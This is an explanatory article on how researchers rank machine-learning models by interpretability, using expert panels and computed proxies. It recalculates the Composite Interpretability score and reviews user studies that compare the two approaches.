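# Ranking machine-learning models by interpretability: expert assessment and analytical proxies

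## What it means to rank models by interpretability

Interpretability is how well a specified group of people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. For example, a loan officer can recompute a credit score that adds up six weighted numbers, but nobody can recompute by hand the output of a network with millions of them. Researchers rank models by interpretability in two main ways. In expert assessment, they ask people with machine-learning knowledge to rate the models. With an analytical proxy, they compute a quantity from the model itself, such as its size, and use it as a stand-in for people's understanding. Proxies are appealing mainly because they take much less time and effort, but they may have little relation to how well people understand the models.

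### Models and their families

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into an output, and a computer derives that rule from examples. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its examples are past borrowers, with a record of each one's income, debt and number of late payments. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as a measurable property of this sort, and a label as the value or category assigned to each example (here, repaid or not). A model contains parameters, numbers that the training program adjusts until the model's outputs closely match the labels. Training produces a fitted model, which the bank can run on new applicants. Predicting a category is called classification, and predicting a quantity, such as a house price, is called regression.

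Models come in families, and a handful of them recur throughout this literature. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

The x's are the features, and b and the w's are the parameters. Logistic regression uses the same sum for classification and passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability between 0 and 1. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the features (is debt above 40% of income?), and each path of answers ends at a leaf that holds a prediction. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds, each grown on a different random sample of the data. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and a function called a kernel allows the boundary to bend. A neural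 network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum, applies a simple nonlinear function and sends the result to the next layer. Deep learning means neural networks with many layers.

### Why anyone ranks them

Sometimes several models are about equally accurate and somebody has to pick one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reports that on structured data with meaningful features, complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past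 crimes is just as accurate. Few people would need a formal ranking to choose between those two. A score would be more helpful for comparing a tree with forty leaves and a linear model with thirty weights, because it is much less obvious which is easier to understand.

Organisations also have to justify their choices to regulators. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) read the European Union's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation as requiring strict transparency from high-risk automated systems. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Such a company would find it convenient to show a regulator an interpretability score, though the score might not mean anything.

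Researchers want to know whether more accurate models are less interpretable, and they need a measure of interpretability to plot one against the other. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) introduced its Composite Interpretability score, which adds together expert ratings and parameter counts, for this purpose. People seem willing to give up some accuracy for explanations. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations, participants said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were more accurate, on average by 6.2% for low-risk uses, 8.2% for medium-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

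### The falling curve

Many discussions of this trade-off go back to one chart. In August 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, called for proposals on explainable AI. In that call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It said the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. The next day Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective bidders the same idea as a chart, with accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal. Model families sit roughly along a falling curve, with deep learning at the upper left, decision trees at the lower right, and random forests, support vector machines and others in between.

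Rudin calls this picture fictional. No data went into it and neither axis has units, so a family's position has no specific meaning. Rudin also doubts that anyone could produce such a curve fairly. It appears to come from running several algorithms on one fixed dataset, which would mean comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. Analysts also normally use the results to find and fix mistakes in the data, then train again, and this goes better with a model they can understand. In the New York project, the team worked this way and found that the most accurate predictors were sparse models, which use few features.

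DARPA presented the chart as an illustration rather than as data. Gunning's slides carry the word "notional". Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* reprinted it in 2019 as a "notional graph", and Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* still showed it in July 2021, by then labelled "circa 2016". People agree that the chart is a sketch, but they disagree about whether accurate models tend to be opaque.

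The evidence that less interpretable models are more accurate is mixed. Atrey and colleagues trained models to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. On automotive products, with one standard method of turning words into numbers, logistic regression got 49.93% right and a neural network 48.13%. On video games, the network was ahead, 51.63% to 50.23%. BERT, a much larger language model, beat both on both datasets, but its developers had already tuned it on product reviews, so its higher accuracy may not be due to its being less interpretable. Across all 26 of their model combinations, accuracy rose only weakly as interpretability fell, with several exceptions.

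Billa and colleagues ran sixteen methods they count as interpretable on 216 real datasets. In regression, the same methods tended to perform best. In classification, the order changed so much between datasets that they found no stable hierarchy, which is a problem for a chart that gives each family one fixed height. Language models may be different. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, built a language model to satisfy regulation of this kind, and they expect the added constraints to reduce performance. Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data, so both could be right.

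A more basic difficulty is that nobody can test the curve without a horizontal axis, and DARPA's axis is in effect an expert assessment by an unknown panel with no stated method. Some later user ratings contradict that assessment.

### Families, fitted models and explanations

The chart ranks model families, which is the most common kind of ranking and probably the least reliable, because members of one family vary so much. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency is simulatability, which is a person's ability to work out a model's output for a given input in reasonable time, without running the model on a computer. A linear model with thousands of features fails that standard, as does a very deep tree, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network could be more transparent than either. Even a single tree's interpretability depends on whether a person needs to follow one prediction or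 understand the whole model. The total number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from the top question to a leaf, so a person might easily follow one applicant's path through a tree that is too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

Still, there is a mathematical way to rank families of models. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares families by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about why a model classified one input as it did. If the questions are harder to answer for one family than for another, that family counts as less interpretable. The paper proves that linear models and trees are both more interpretable than neural networks in this sense, assuming P ≠ NP, a standard conjecture which says, roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions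 are easy to check. It finds no clear order between linear models and trees, because the result depends on the question. However, this ranking measures work for a computer, and a person may find quite different things hard.

A ranking of fitted models compares specific models, such as a tree with twelve leaves and a linear model with eight weights. This is the ranking that matters to someone choosing a model. Billa and colleagues doubt that anyone can make such comparisons consistently and objectively across model classes. They use sparsity for linear models and size for trees, and decline to put the two on one scale.

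Researchers can also rank explanations added after a model is trained. Such an explanation is often a second, simpler model that imitates the original, and Rudin insists on distinguishing the two. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original 10% of the time. Even perfect agreement would not show that both use the same features. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation can therefore be easy to understand but misleading about the model, so a good rank for the explanation should not count as a good rank for the model.

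### Evaluating with people and without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the model's help while researchers check whether the doctors make fewer errors. This gives the strongest evidence and takes the most effort. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Researchers might show participants an explanation and an input and ask them to predict the model's output, or ask them which of two explanations is better. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a formal quantity, such as sparsity, and compares models on it.

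Expert assessment does not fit neatly into this scheme. It involves people, but an expert can give neural networks a 4 out of 5 without performing any task with one. The closest match is probably the exercise where participants pick the better of two explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim regard as a basic test of face validity. Such opinions should be treated with some caution. Participants in *HIVE* rated their own understanding at an average of 3.8 after doing a task with the method, on a scale where 3 is fair and 4 is good. The average fell to 3.5 after they saw how well they had done.

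Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once someone has validated it on people, for instance in a human-grounded experiment. They allow exceptions for methods that are still immature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Otherwise, a claim that one method is more interpretable because its trees are smaller depends on evidence that people understand smaller trees better. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) is an example of work that starts by testing people. The researchers asked survey participants multiple-choice questions about the outputs of mathematical formulas and measured simulatability by the rate of correct answers.

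DARPA had planned a similar mix in 2016, with automated checks that developers could run often, tests on crowd workers perhaps monthly, and intensive human experiments once a year. But Gunning and Aha wrote that researchers have to assess explanations by how they help users, even though measuring explainability automatically would be convenient.

### Structural and functional measures

Some proxies are structural measures, which a researcher computes from the form of a model. One is tree depth, the largest number of questions between the top of a decision tree and a leaf. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) point out in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* that many such measures only work within one class of model. Tree depth, for example, cannot be computed for a neural network.

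Functional measures depend only on how a model's outputs change with its inputs, so they apply to any model. One of those that Molnar and colleagues propose is interaction strength. Suppose a credit model adds 20 points for a steady job and 10 points for savings, whatever else is true of the applicant. The two effects are separate, and interaction strength is zero. Now suppose savings earn points only if the applicant also has a job. The effect of one feature then depends on the other, and no sum of separate effects can reproduce the model exactly. Interaction strength is the share of the model's behaviour that such a sum misses. (The vocabulary is unfortunate here. Functionally-grounded evaluation, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, covers structural measures as well as functional ones.)

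Structural and functional measures can give very different results for the same pair of models. On a dataset about superconductivity, Molnar and colleagues fitted a decision tree of depth two, which has at most three splits. Its interaction strength was 0.22, close to the 0.25 of a random forest that used all 81 features, although the tree is far simpler by size. Conversely, *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) warns that a model with low values on functional measures can still be complex, even if its overall behaviour is easy to summarise afterwards.

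Atrey and colleagues want to replace the experts in their score with analytical factors such as feature importance (how much a model's predictions or accuracy depend on each feature) and decision boundaries (the surfaces in input space where a classifier's answer changes). That would make rankings faster and easier to repeat. To replace a panel, a computed score should at least put models in roughly the same order as the panel does. Even then, it might only reproduce the panel's mistakes about what users can do with a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which proxies suit which real tasks.

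## Building a ranking from expert ratings

Atrey and colleagues turned a panel's opinions into a ranking with their Composite Interpretability score, using arithmetic simple enough to redo by hand. They needed one number for each of their 26 ways of predicting star ratings from review text. Many of these chain two programs, one that turns the words into numbers and another that turns the numbers into a rating, so the score had to cover combinations as well as single models.

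### The panel and the formula

Twenty experts rated six models: VADER, naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network and BERT. VADER is a list of words with positive or negative values and rules for combining them, with no trained parameters. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word appears in reviews with each star rating, then combines those frequencies as if words occurred independently.

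Each expert scored the models from 1 to 5 on simplicity, transparency and explainability, with 5 as the least interpretable. Roughly, simplicity concerns how straightforward a model's structure is, transparency how easily a person can see its inner workings, and explainability how well someone can account for its predictions. The fourth ingredient, the number of parameters, needs no experts. The formula is:

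score = 0.2 × S/S_max + 0.2 × T/T_max + 0.2 × E/E_max + 0.4 × P/P_max

S, T and E are the model's average ratings on the three criteria, and P is its parameter count. Each maximum is the highest value among the six models. BERT has the highest value on all four, so it scores 1.00. Atrey and colleagues cannot have divided the ratings by 5, the top of the scale, because that would give BERT 0.94. A higher score means a less interpretable model.

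The first five columns of numbers below come from Atrey and colleagues. The last two are recalculations.

| Model | Simplicity | Transparency | Explainability | Parameters | Printed score | Formula redone | Log of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logistic regression | 1.55 | 1.70 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.30 | 2.55 | 2.60 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
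| Support vector machine | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.25 | 20,131 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 67,845 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| BERT | 4.60 | 4.40 | 4.50 | 183.7 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three criteria seem to measure nearly the same thing. Each model's average ratings on them differ by at most 0.30, so the formula comes close to counting one opinion three times. The panel also barely separated the top two models. VADER beat logistic regression by 0.10 on simplicity and 0.10 on transparency, and tied on explainability. With twenty raters, that is a difference of four points across sixty pairs of ratings, and slightly different ratings from a few experts could have reversed it. The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed.

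### Redoing the arithmetic

For logistic regression, the three ratings contribute 0.2 × (1.55/4.60 + 1.70/4.40 + 1.55/4.50), or 0.214. The parameter count adds less than a hundred-millionth. The score should therefore be 0.21, but Atrey and colleagues report 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.42 for the support vector machine and 0.54 for the neural network, but they report 0.45 and 0.57.

Rounding in the ratings does not explain this, since an average of twenty whole-number ratings is always an exact multiple of 0.05, and no single divisor reproduces all the printed scores. The paper's text also gives VADER a score of 0, while the table gives 0.20. These small errors do not change the order of the six models, but anyone adding a seventh should recalculate the other scores first.

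### What the parameter count does

Parameter count carries 40% of the weight, twice as much as any single criterion, but in practice it affects only BERT's score. Dividing the neural network's 67,845 parameters by BERT's 183.7 million gives 0.00037, which adds 0.00015 to the neural network's score after multiplying by 0.4. The support vector machine's parameters add 0.00004. For every model except BERT, the score is effectively the panel's ratings on a scale that stops at 0.6. BERT's size adds 0.4 to its score.

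That added amount accounts for most of the distance between BERT and the other models. BERT and the neural network are 0.46 apart, but only 0.06 of that comes from the experts' ratings. The panel rated the two fairly similarly, though a reader who saw the plot without the table might think it found BERT drastically harder to understand than an ordinary neural network.

The score also depends on which models are in the comparison. If someone added a language model with 100 billion parameters and the panel rated it no worse than BERT, BERT's parameter term would fall from 0.4 to 0.0007 and its score from 1.00 to 0.60.

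A logarithmic scale would be more natural for counts that run from 3 to 183.7 million. The last column of the table uses the logarithm of one plus the parameter count, so that VADER's count of zero stays at zero. On this scale, the neural network scores 0.78. Its distance from BERT shrinks from 0.46 to 0.22, while the distance between naive Bayes and the support vector machine grows from 0.09 to 0.24.

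The order of the six models does not change because all three sets of ratings and the parameter counts rank them the same way, apart from a tie between VADER and logistic regression on explainability. For single models, the formula therefore adds nothing to the panel's order, since any positive weights would produce the same ranking and affect only the gaps between scores.

### How many inputs did these models have?

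The neural network's printed parameter count, 67,845, looks too small for a model that reads text. Its layers have 512, 128 and 5 units, with one output for each star rating. Each unit has one weight per input plus a constant. With two inputs, the first layer has 2 × 512 + 512 = 1,536 parameters, the second has 512 × 128 + 128 = 65,664, and the last has 128 × 5 + 5 = 645, which add up to the printed count.

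So the count seems to describe a network with two inputs. The paper doesn't state this, but two of the other counts also fit models with two inputs. A logistic regression with two features has three parameters, two weights and a constant. A naive Bayes model with two features and five classes has fifteen, ten feature probabilities and five class probabilities.

Text models normally take far more than two inputs. The simplest method gives every distinct word its own input, and there are typically more than 100,000 distinct words, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. With 100,000 inputs, the same network would have about 51.3 million parameters, roughly 750 times the number in the table, and its score would rise from 0.54 to 0.65. Logistic regression in its usual five-class form would have 500,005 parameters, over seven times the table's count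 for the neural network.

Atrey and colleagues may have meant the counts as a rough illustration of each family, measured on a toy problem. If so, the score combines an opinion about a family with the size of one small model from it, and neither describes the models whose accuracy they plotted. The mistake, if it is one, has little effect on the published scores because BERT is so much larger than the other models. It would matter much more on a logarithmic scale, where logistic regression with 500,005 parameters would score 0.49 instead of 0.24.

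BERT's parameter count may also be slightly off. The model appears to be nlptown's *bert-base-multilingual-uncased-sentiment*, which has a 669 MB weights file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At the usual four bytes per parameter, that is about 167 million parameters rather than the reported 183.7 million. BERT would still score 1.00, since the formula divides its count by itself.

### Adding up a chain

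Atrey and colleagues score a chain by adding the scores of its modules, since each module is one more thing for a person to understand. This reasoning is plausible, but the results can be strange.

One of their chains starts with Word2Vec, which gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The neural network then predicts the rating from those numbers. This chain scores 1.32 and BERT alone scores 1.00, so the chain ranks as less interpretable. Few people who work with these systems would agree. BERT also turns words into embeddings, in its first layer, and then passes them through many more layers than the small network has. It scores lower mainly because it counts as one module. Splitting BERT into an embedding step and a classifier, as the chain is split, would give it two scores to add.

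Subtracting the neural network's 0.57 leaves 0.75 for Word2Vec. Atrey and colleagues themselves scored the embedding methods, rather than asking the panel to do so. More than half of the chain's total is therefore the judgement of a few researchers, though it is placed on the same scale as the average opinion of twenty experts.

A sum also has no upper limit. Five modules as simple as logistic regression would score 1.10 and rank below BERT, even if a person could follow every step. An alternative is to give a chain the score of its least interpretable module, on the theory that one opaque step makes the whole chain opaque. Word2Vec with the neural network would then score 0.75 and rank above BERT. This seems closer to common sense for that pair, but it ignores the effort of keeping several steps in mind. Choosing between the two rules requires testing how well people understand such chains.

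The weights made no difference to the order of single models, but they matter when the scores of chained models are added. With the published weights, logistic regression on top of Word2Vec scores 0.97, just better than BERT. Dropping the parameter count and weighting each of the three ratings by one third raises logistic regression's score to 0.36. Assuming Word2Vec stays at 0.75, the chain then scores 1.11 and falls behind BERT. Whether the chain or BERT ranks as more interpretable therefore depends on weights that have no particular justification.

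### Attempts to do without the panel

Atrey and colleagues list the need for experts as a limitation, because scoring a new model requires finding people to rate it. They hoped to use feature importance and decision boundaries instead, but they do not appear to have published a version that does. Other researchers have since built composite scores from some of the same components, though these have tended to still use experts in a different role.

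*Medical priority fusion* (2025) presents a system for detecting anomalies in prenatal tests and scores its interpretability using weights based on surveys of physicians. The weights are 0.3 for the clarity of the decision-tree rules, 0.25 for the probabilities from naive Bayes, 0.25 for a component on features and 0.2 for one on clinical use. The system scores 80%, where higher is better. Surveying physicians is more defensible than simply picking the weights, since the people who will use the system decide what matters. However, the components fit the system suspiciously well, because it contains a decision tree and naive Bayes, and the score rewards clear trees and clear naive Bayes outputs. The study also reports 67% for LIME and 72% for SHAP, two common methods for explaining the predictions of any model, but it is hard to see what a score for decision-tree rules would mean for either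 of them.

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), which compares models on healthcare data, is closer to what Atrey and colleagues had in mind. One component uses the number of parameters, layers and attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate one input to another), weighed against any built-in aids to interpretation. Another measures how faithfully explanations of individual predictions match what the model does. A third uses feature importance but still depends on expert judgement, because a model does well if it relies on the features clinicians would expect, such as haemoglobin and ferritin for iron deficiency.

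A score that marks a model down for relying on an odd feature measures whether experts agree with the model, which is worth knowing but is different from interpretability. A rule that diagnoses iron deficiency from the patient's room number would be medically worthless, but anyone could understand it and would therefore spot the problem immediately. Catching such mistakes is one of the main reasons to want an interpretable model.

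A model's ranking of features can also be used in place of an expert's. *Feature Ranking in Credit-Risk with Qudit-Based Networks* (2025) treats logistic regression's order of features as the correct one. Another model's distance from it is the number of insertions, deletions or swaps needed to make the two orders match. Suppose logistic regression ranks income first, debt second and late payments third, while a random forest reverses the first two. One swap makes the orders match, so the distance is 1, and the random forest counts as fairly interpretable.

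The calculation needs no panel and gives the same result every time. But logistic regression gets a perfect score by definition, however many features it has. A random forest with a thousand trees would get one too if it ranked the features identically, even though its trees would be no easier to read. The measure also penalises a model for detecting something that logistic regression does not, which is usually the reason for trying a more complex model.

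### Family first, then size

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, order the model families using a ranking from earlier literature. They then sort the models within each family by number of parameters, rather than adding ratings to parameter counts. They reason that the family determines what sort of function a person has to understand, and the parameter count measures how much of it there is.

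Suppose the order of families is linear models, then trees, then neural networks. Linear models with 3 and 30 weights, trees with 5 and 50 nodes, and a neural network with 40 weights would then rank 1 to 5 in that order. Adding a linear model with 10 weights would put it in second place and push the last four down by one. As Obster and colleagues point out, the ranks only make sense for a fixed set of models. A rank of 4 in one study is therefore not comparable to a rank of 4 in another.

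Unlike the Composite Interpretability score, this method does not require anyone to decide how many parameters are worth one point of expert opinion, and it does not let one huge model compress the differences among the rest. Its drawback is that a model's size never outweighs its family. Obster and colleagues note that a linear model with one feature is easier to interpret than one with a thousand, but on their scale the model with a thousand still ranks above the smallest possible tree. Lipton's compact neural network could never rank above a very large linear model. Billa and colleagues, who decline to put linear models and trees on one scale, would reject the first step.

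Obster and colleagues acknowledge that the order of families is subjective and that the rankings in the literature disagree. They say that several evaluators reached a consensus and that other users can substitute their own order. Another weakness is that the second step counts every parameter equally, whether its effect on the prediction is large or almost zero. They suggest that future versions could weight parameters by their effects.

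The two scoring systems would also treat chains of models differently. For text or images, Obster and colleagues propose that if an early stage produces something people can interpret, a researcher could score only the function from there to the final output. For example, BERT might read a review and produce a star rating, which logistic regression then combines with the product's price. Obster and colleagues would allow this to be scored as a small logistic regression, whereas Atrey and colleagues would add BERT's 1.00 to logistic regression's 0.22. Which approach is better probably depends on whether the user needs to know where BERT's rating came from.

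### Accuracy as a test of the scale

Obster and colleagues built their scale to find out whether less interpretable models predict better. They used daily bicycle counts from four cities, along with data on weather, public holidays, lockdowns and the opening of temporary bike lanes. They trained the models on half of the data and tested them on the other half. For each model family, they fitted one model with few parameters, one with many, and one tuned by trying 25 combinations of settings. Linear models had no settings to tune. They measured accuracy by R², which they define as the correlation between predicted and actual counts.

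Among the models classed as intrinsically interpretable, the rank correlation between the scale and R² was 0.36, so less interpretable models tended to predict better. Among black-box models, such as random forests and neural networks, it was close to zero (−0.05). With tuned models only, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.20, respectively. It is unclear whether these are Spearman's or Kendall's correlations, because the methods section describes Spearman's but the caption of the results table names Kendall's. The two usually give different values for the same data.

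The effect is also modest. For the interpretable models, each place down the scale was associated with a 0.004 increase in R², so a model ten places further down would be expected to have an R² about 0.04 higher. Obster and colleagues point out that interpretable forms of boosting, which build a model from many small corrections, were often more accurate than the black boxes.

They then argue that because accuracy is an objective measure, its association with the scale "validates the definition of the scale". But this only follows if less interpretable models really are more accurate, which is what the study was supposed to find out. The correlation could be evidence for the scale if we already accepted the trade-off, or for the trade-off if we already trusted the scale, but it cannot establish both.

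If a correlation with accuracy validates the scale for interpretable models, the lack of one for black-box models should count against using the scale there. Obster and colleagues do remark that the scale better suits models with a natural interpretation, but they mostly treat the missing correlation as a discovery that the trade-off does not apply to black-box models. The scale has little chance of failing if a correlation counts as support for it and the lack of one counts as a finding about the models.

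A correlation with accuracy could also appear for reasons unrelated to understanding. More flexible models can fit more complicated patterns, so almost any measure of flexibility should correlate with accuracy on data that contain such patterns. In the bicycle study, the logarithm of the parameter count alone had a correlation of 0.20 with R² across all models. Training time might well correlate with accuracy too, even though it doesn't measure how well people understand a model.

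Conversely, a perfect measure of interpretability would fail this test wherever interpretability and accuracy don't trade off, which may be common. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off on tabular data, the same broad type of data as the bicycle counts. Rudin went further in an April 2026 keynote, arguing that the supposed trade-off is often wrong, according to *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a write-up by INFORMS, the professional society that hosted the talk. If they are right, a strong correlation with accuracy would be a reason to question whether the scale measures interpretability.

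Obster and colleagues also suggest estimating a model's accuracy from its place on the scale, to narrow down the settings worth trying. A correlation of 0.36 is rather weak for that purpose. If it is Spearman's, a model's place on the scale accounts for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy ranks among interpretable models. If it is Kendall's, which is usually smaller than Spearman's on the same data, the association is probably stronger, but most of the variation would still be unexplained. Testing the candidates on held-out data would usually be safer.

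For future work, they suggest better checks on the scale, such as surveying people about which models they find interpretable and testing whether experts interpret a model correctly. The test would be particularly useful because it could give a low rank to a model that every expert on the panel had rated highly.

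## How far experts and users agree

The best argument for asking people about a model is that interpretability depends on who has to understand it and why. Suppose two linear credit models each have six weights and a constant. One uses familiar quantities such as income and debt, and the other uses coded variables from a credit bureau's internal system. Both have seven parameters, but a loan officer can only make sense of the first. A human rater would notice this and can also allow for the audience, since a statistician may find a table of coefficients easy to understand and a loan officer may not.

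The importance of an explanation's qualities also depends on what the explanation is for. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how important twelve qualities of an explanation are in different situations. For someone finding out what a system can do, ease of understanding averaged 4.24 and completeness (whether the explanation covers everything the system uses) averaged 3.45. For someone auditing the system, the averages were 3.60 and 4.28. A model that is easy to grasp in outline but hard to trace in full might therefore rank well for new users and poorly for auditors, even though its parameter count is the same for both.

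Compactness, the quality closest to what measures of size capture, came eleventh out of twelve, which suggests that people care about brevity mainly as a means to something else. Size may still matter, because short explanations may be easier to understand, and people rated ease of understanding fairly highly.

People can also judge whether a model uses its features sensibly. In *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues propose a measure of this called justifiability, which they treat as separate from comprehensibility. They apply it to credit scoring, where one constraint from domain knowledge might be that a higher income should not lower an applicant's score. Someone has to supply these constraints, so the measure still needs human judgement.

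All of this would be worth much less if raters contradicted each other.

### Five models and 201 medical students

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, compared the usual order of model families with what users think. They recruited 223 medical students online and kept 201 after removing careless responses. One hundred students rated models that predict heart disease from 13 patient features, using a dataset of 303 patients. The other 101 rated models that detect tumours in brain scans of 224 × 224 pixels.

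Each student saw five models' explanations of particular predictions, in random order, and rated each model's explanations from 1 to 7. Herm and colleagues showed only explanations built into a model, such as the diagram of a decision tree, and a deep network has no built-in explanation. They also withheld the models' accuracy so that it would not sway the ratings.

The table gives the median ratings, next to the order that Herm and colleagues pieced together from earlier literature.

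| Model | Place in the literature | Heart data | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Random forest | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The students ranked deep networks last, as in the literature, but there was little other agreement. On the heart data, they reversed the literature's order for three of the ten pairs by putting the decision tree above linear regression, and the random forest above both linear regression and the support vector machine. Herm and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the tree and the forest, or between linear regression and the support vector machine. They conclude that the models form three groups (trees and forests, then models with coefficients, then deep networks) rather than a smooth curve. Wanner, Herm and colleagues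 (2021), in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, had already run a similar study on four datasets and found that the results varied with the situation.

The forest's high rating is the least believable number in the table. Each forest contained 100 trees, and Herm and colleagues suspect that the forest did so well because the students did not see them all. Tracing one prediction would require following 100 paths and combining the results, so the median of 5 probably reflects how readable a single tree is.

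The support vector machine's rating is also hard to interpret. Herm and colleagues group it with linear regression because both provide a weight for each feature. But they used a radial kernel, whose curved boundary gives no single weight per feature. Any weights the students saw could only have approximated the model.

The students also disagreed with each other. According to the published analysis of variance, the choice of model accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings on each dataset. The rest comes from differences among students, including some who generally gave higher ratings than others.

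A second experiment suggests that presentation matters about as much as the model. Ninety-eight participants rated one brain-scan network with no explanation and with five kinds of post-hoc explanation. The median rating was 2 with no explanation, 3 with a picture of the areas the network relies on in general, and 6 with a picture of the areas that mattered for the particular scan. Ratings of this one network covered the same range as those of all five models on the heart data. An expert who rates "neural networks" as a family has to imagine how the network is presented, and two experts may well imagine different presentations.

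### Experts and lay people

Experts and lay people seem to want similar things from an explanation. In Liao and colleagues' survey, both groups gave the highest rank to faithfulness, which means that the explanation is true to how the system works. Openness about the system's uncertainty and about the explanation's limits came next. The Spearman rank correlation between the two groups' overall rankings of the twelve qualities is 0.90.

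Crowd workers cared more than experts about tailoring explanations to the user (an average rating of 3.88 against 3.14) and less about compactness (2.98 against 3.45). Both groups were small, and they gave opinions about imagined situations rather than reacting to real explanations.

Experts and users who agree on criteria may still disagree about models, though. An expert and a medical student could both want a model that is easy to understand but disagree about whether linear regression qualifies, because the expert has spent years reading coefficients. Herm and colleagues suggest that their students may have lacked the knowledge to follow the displays for linear regression and support vector machines. Of the 100 students who rated the heart models, 44 had no experience with AI. If people like them are going to use the model, a rating should reflect their difficulty, which an expert panel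 would have to guess at.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking the users themselves does not fully solve the problem, because people can feel that they understand an explanation and be wrong. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw explanations of either a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicts the risk of disease. There were four kinds:

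- a chart of feature importance
- a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual, which is a small change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree diagram

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first was about something the explanation showed. The second was about something it left out, so the correct answer was "impossible to infer".

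On questions about what the explanations showed, 85% of participants answered correctly with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. The last figure is no better than guessing between true and false, which is poor for models that researchers routinely call interpretable. On questions about what the explanations left out, participants did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% were right.

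For example, the importance chart might show that glucose matters most to the model overall, but it doesn't show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk. Many participants thought they could tell this from the chart. Those who made this kind of mistake with it were more confident in their answers than those who saw that the chart could not settle the question.

Participants rated the map and the importance chart as the easiest to understand, but they were worse at recognising the limits of these two than those of counterfactuals. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also easier to misread. They connect this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand things far more deeply than they do. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because neither the map nor the chart differed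 significantly from the model itself in the study's main regression. Still, the finding is a serious problem for any ranking based on how easy people say a model is to understand.

Participants also overlooked the limits of explanations more often with decision trees than with logistic regression. The students in Herm and colleagues' study rated trees highest, so trees may seem somewhat clearer than they are. However, the two studies used different participants and displays, and the difference between trees and logistic regression was modest.

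### Measuring agreement within a panel

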